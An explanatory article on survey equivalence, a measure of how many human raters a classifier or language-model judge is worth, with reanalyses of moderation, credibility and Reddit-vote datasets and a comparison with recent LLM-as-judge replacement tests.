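A classifier's average agreement with raters is meaningful only if the raters represent the people it will affect. Resnick and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms scoring well against workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, can score worse against other groups. Adding more raters from an unrepresentative pool makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

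Groups can differ a great deal in what they object to. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, also suggest that disagreement about hate speech may reflect systematic differences in opinion.

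Single-rater scoring gives a minority weight in proportion to its size, but it does not show who disagrees with the classifier. Suppose 80% of a platform's users belong to a group in which 10% of people would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 70% would. Overall, 22% of users would call it toxic. A classifier that never flags these comments would match the majority vote of all users every time. It would agree with 78% of users overall, but with only 30% of the smaller group.

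Survey equivalence would not reveal the problem either, because the calculation ignores who gave each label. The result would be the same if the objections came equally from both groups. Resnick and colleagues recommend calculating survey equivalence separately for each group of interest, using labels from members of that group. A classifier might be equivalent to several raters for one group and less than one for another.

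That requires enough labels from each group. Where they are scarce, Resnick and colleagues suggest adapting a method from *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model to predict how each individual rater would label an item. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, such as one with more women and Black members for decisions about online harassment, and the model predicts its verdict. In a field evaluation, the diverse juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Gordon and colleagues designed the method to classify items, as an alternative to majority votes that override minority groups' labels, but Resnick and colleagues would use the simulated jurors as raters for evaluating classifiers. The scores would then depend on how well the model predicts the judgments of people missing from the data, and an evaluator could check that only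 by collecting some of their labels.

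## What has it shown in practice, and when would it justify replacing human raters?

Resnick and colleagues applied survey equivalence to three datasets from earlier research, covering personal attacks, news credibility and Reddit votes. The two trained classifiers they evaluated date from around 2017, so the results illustrate how the measure behaves but provide little evidence about current software.

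### Three reanalyses

Wulczyn and colleagues trained the first classifier to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia. Resnick and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 comments from a set of 23,179, each labeled by 10 to 20 people. Using the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner and cross-entropy, they got a survey equivalence of 4.24 for the classifier's original probabilities and 7.63 after calibrating them. The second figure has a wide error range because the power curve is nearly flat at that height.

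Wulczyn and colleagues found that the same classifier did better than groups of three raters and worse than groups of five. Resnick and colleagues attribute the gap between that result and their own to two differences in method. The original study scored everything against the combined labels of ten raters (their majority vote in one comparison, their average in the other), and half of its test comments came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The choice of score probably matters as well. One of the original comparisons used the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the comments. When Resnick and colleagues used that score in their 2021 paper, they got a survey equivalence of 3.77 raters, which is within the original range, even though they still used a single evaluation rater and a random sample.

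The second classifier estimates how credible people find a news event. For the CredBank dataset, 30 crowd workers read tweets about each of 1,377 events and rated the event on a five-point scale, which Resnick and colleagues reduced to "certainly accurate" or anything else. The classifier analyses the language of the tweets and predicts whether the share of workers who chose "certainly accurate" was over 90%, 80–90%, 60–80% or under 60%. Its creators reported precision (how often a predicted range was right) and recall (the share of events in a range that it found) of 50 to 75%, much better than guessing without reading the tweets.

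The classifier's survey equivalence was only 0.48 because workers' answers barely varied across its four outputs. Workers chose "certainly accurate" 83.1% of the time when it predicted over 90%, and 80.0%, 77.6% and 77.7% of the time for the three lower ranges. Always predicting the base rate of 79.7% does nearly as well, so the classifier's information gain is just 0.0023 bits.

One human label isn't very informative here either. If one worker chooses "certainly accurate", the chance that another will do so rises only to 81.4%, and after any other answer it falls to 73.1%. These figures give an information gain of about 0.005 bits for one rater. The classifier therefore provides about half as much information as a single rater, but the 0.48 alone doesn't show how little a single rater provides.

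The third "classifier" is Reddit's voting system. In an earlier study, people played an online game in which they chose which of two images from a Reddit forum they preferred. Resnick and colleagues treated the image with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as Reddit's prediction. People preferred that image about 57 to 58% of the time, which gives a survey equivalence of 2.39. Although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, a poll of three people would predict the next person's preference better than those votes did.

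Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people, so early votes can influence later ones, and the final score may not reflect what all the viewers thought. Few of the pairs had similar scores, so near-ties explain only part of the result. Resnick and colleagues add that a classifier might do better if it also used the size of the lead.

The frequency combiner's overconfidence raises all these figures:

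| Combiner, scored with cross-entropy | Wikipedia, uncalibrated | Wikipedia, calibrated | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Bayesian Combiner | 4.24 | 7.63 | 2.39 |
| Frequency combiner | 9.49 | 16.43 | 11.37 |

On the Reddit data, the frequency combiner does worse than the base rate until panels reach about nine raters. Combining ratings by majority vote gives a survey equivalence of 4.57 with percent agreement and 3.87 with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The frequency combiner's figures are inflated, but those for majority votes and the ROC curve are valid measures of different things, namely matching or ranking labels. A survey equivalence is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the combiner and the score used.

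### Crowd workers and journalists

Survey equivalence can also compare two groups of people. In *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments* (2023), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues used it to find how many crowd workers it takes to match a panel of journalists at judging whether articles are misleading. They recruited liberal and conservative workers to judge 374 articles.

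The workers did the task in one of three ways. In the "no research" condition, they viewed an article and judged it. In the "individual research" condition, they searched for evidence before judging it. In the "collective research" condition, they instead reviewed links that workers in the individual condition had found. Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives, and individual research brought the workers' judgments closest to the journalists'.

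To calculate the equivalence, the researchers held out one journalist's ratings and measured how well panels of crowd workers and panels of other journalists predicted them. The 2021 paper had outlined this use of the method, in which the evaluator draws one power curve for amateurs and another for experts, scores both against a single expert, and finds which panel sizes score the same. Because raters answered on a numerical scale, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which counts discrete labels, was not well suited to the data. The surveyequivalence library can instead average a panel's answers and score the average by its correlation with the held-out rater's answers.

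Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues found that, in the individual research condition, a panel of sixteen or more crowd workers did better than a panel of three journalists. That is about five workers per journalist, so a platform would save money by using crowd workers if a journalist's judgment cost more than about five times as much as a worker's, including the worker's search time.

The result shows that crowd workers can predict a journalist's opinion, which is weaker than showing that they can identify misinformation. If journalists tend to make the same mistake, a panel that also makes it will score higher than one that doesn't. In the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), Resnick said it was reasonable to use crowd workers' judgments as a proxy for the truth when journalists are too expensive or unavailable,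 but only if the workers search for evidence first.

The researchers scored both groups against the same standard, which was important. Resnick and colleagues warn against the tempting shortcut of comparing how closely a classifier correlates with all the raters' combined judgment to how closely one human correlates with another. In that warning they cite Allen and colleagues (2021), who had also compared crowd workers with professional fact-checkers.

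Suppose any two fact-checkers' ratings have a correlation of 0.60, and a crowd's average rating has a correlation of 0.54 with any one fact-checker's. The crowd is then worse than a second fact-checker at predicting a fact-checker's ratings. But averaging three fact-checkers' ratings cancels some of their individual variation, so the crowd's correlation with that average is about 0.63 (if all three use the scale equally widely). Anyone who compared 0.63 with 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the crowd was better than a fact-checker.

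### When is a classifier ready to replace people?

In the 2021 paper, Resnick and colleagues say a classifier is "ready to go into production" when its survey equivalence is higher than the number of people who would otherwise judge each item. Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter typically relied on one moderator per item, so their threshold would be one. Resnick and colleagues argue that relying on one person alone is hard to defend once a classifier predicts a person's judgment better than a second person can.

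By this rule, the CredBank classifier could not replace even one rater. The Wikipedia classifier could replace a single moderator under any of the scores above. On a platform that uses panels of five, the decision would depend on the scoring method. The classifier would pass with a survey equivalence of 7.63, but fail with 4.24, the result without calibration, or 3.77, the result using the area under the ROC curve.

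Elsewhere in the 2021 paper, Resnick and colleagues say that a platform should replace the human judgments or at least combine them with the classifier's. Survey equivalence cannot settle whether replacing or combining is better, because it scores the classifier and the people separately. If a classifier equivalent to one moderator detects the same things as the moderator, using both gains little, but if it detects different things, using both could be much better than using either alone.

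Even a classifier that easily passes the threshold may not be good enough to use. In the current version of the paper, Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that will moderate comments only if its decisions agree with at least 80% of human labels. If people disagree so much that no process can reach 80%, the company may decide not to moderate at all, even if a classifier is equivalent to ten raters. Many newspapers made a similar choice when they closed their online comment sections.

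Resnick and colleagues also warn of a "fixed environment fallacy", the assumption that items and raters will stay the same after a classifier goes into use. If a journal adopts a language model that is equivalent to five peer reviewers, authors may learn what the model scores highly and write their papers accordingly, making its scores a worse guide to reviewers' opinions. Raters can also change. If a classifier removes most of the blatant attacks on a platform, people may start to call milder comments attacks, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A survey equivalence measured before deployment may then be out of date, and the platform would have to keep collecting human labels to find out.

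Human panels can also do more than predict what another person would say. Peer reviewers maintain the standards of their discipline and take responsibility for decisions, and new scholars learn partly by reviewing. Experts may also be better than a classifier at noticing that the items have changed or that an unusual context matters. Resnick and colleagues therefore accept that replacing a panel may be undesirable even if the classifier's survey equivalence is higher than the number of people on the panel.

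### How many people is a language model worth?

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text for sentiment, toxicity and other matters of judgment. Resnick and colleagues now recommend survey equivalence for evaluating these models, and suggest converting the result into the cost of the equivalent human labour.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, had GPT-5 judge how well different types of advertisement would fit at various points in a chatbot's answer. Its ratings followed the average of the other participants' ratings more closely than those of 29 of the 36 people did. That comparison ranks the model among individual raters but doesn't give the number of raters whose combined ratings would be as accurate as the model's. No group without ties to Resnick and his 2021 co-authors appears to have published a survey equivalence.

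Others have arrived at similar measures. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that a single language-model estimate of a group's view is about as accurate as combining three to five labels from people in the group. The model doesn't have to be very accurate to achieve this. Suppose 70% of a group would call a comment toxic. One person's label is either 0 or 1, so its expected squared error as an estimate of 0.70 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging n people's labels reduces the expected error to 0.21/n. A model that estimates 45% is off by 25 percentage points, which is a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625. The model is therefore as accurate as the average of 0.21 / 0.0625, or about 3.4, people's labels.

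A model with a larger bias would be equivalent to fewer human raters, and the bias may be worse for some groups. Resnick and colleagues cite evidence that when language models answer on behalf of marginalised groups, their answers resemble outsiders' stereotypes more than those groups' own views.

Many models together can be worth only a few people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the share of models that chose each answer with the share of people who did. Measured by squared error, the 32 models together were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. The models tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0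 and 3.7 people.

Li and colleagues score against the full distribution of human answers, whereas survey equivalence scores against one rater at a time. With squared error, the two standards give the same result, because scoring against a random rater adds the same amount to the models' error and the human panels' error. Li and colleagues use the raw share of a human panel that chose each answer, as the frequency combiner does. But using a Bayesian combiner instead would make small human panels more accurate, so the 32 models would be worth fewer people.

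They also calculate a second set of figures, from 4.2 to 6.5 people, based on how varied the models' errors are. Li and colleagues show that a panel with more varied errors can be less accurate, so an evaluator who wants to replace human labels should use the lower figures.

### Tests that give a yes or no answer

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It requires at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks on each item whether that rater or the model agrees better with the remaining raters. The model beats the rater if it agrees better significantly more often, after an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters. They tried six models on ten datasets, and at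 least one model passed on nine of them.

This is close to asking whether a model's survey equivalence is above one, but the test counts how many items the model wins and ignores the margins. Suppose eleven people label 100 items, and the researcher leaves out one of them:

| Items | Others who agree with the model | Others who agree with the left-out person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
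| 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 60 | Same label | Same label |

The model wins on 30 items and loses on 10, so it beats this person. But the model's losses are much larger than its wins, so the person's average agreement with the others is two percentage points higher. Scoring against one rater at a time would favour the person.

Another approach is to replace some of the human labels with the model's and see whether agreement changes. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a model passes if Krippendorff's alpha stays statistically equivalent after the replacement. The model passed on a set of film ratings but failed on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, although alpha barely changed. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues object that such a test can fail a model for increasing agreement, even if the model captures the annotators' shared opinion better than a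 typical person does.

The test used by Omar and colleagues fails a model only if it reduces agreement. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and recalculates alpha. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by no more than 10%, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. When each model used its best prompting technique, the number rose to 95. Like survey equivalence, the test doesn't require knowing who gave each label.

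Passing any of these tests supports replacing one annotator with the model, but a forum with three moderators per post would still not know whether the model could replace all three. Survey equivalence estimates that. The tests' practical advantage is that they limit the risk of approving a bad model by chance, and Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, whereas an estimate of survey equivalence from so few items could be very imprecise. All of these methods use human labels as the standard, so none can detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

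The case for replacement also depends on which people the model would replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models and crowd workers with the human coders from 14 published papers. The models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14. For one paper, alpha with the coders was 0.502 for the models and 0.121 for the crowd workers. The comparison used a small sample weighted towards contested texts. It supports using models in place of crowd workers for this kind of coding, but it doesn't show that models could replace the coders, because the coders' labels were the standard for comparison.

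Researchers may be able to use models alongside human raters instead of replacing them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every item and people rate only a subsample. Kim shows how to calculate how many human ratings a study needs, and recommends collecting more of them for the kinds of items where the model predicts human ratings poorly.
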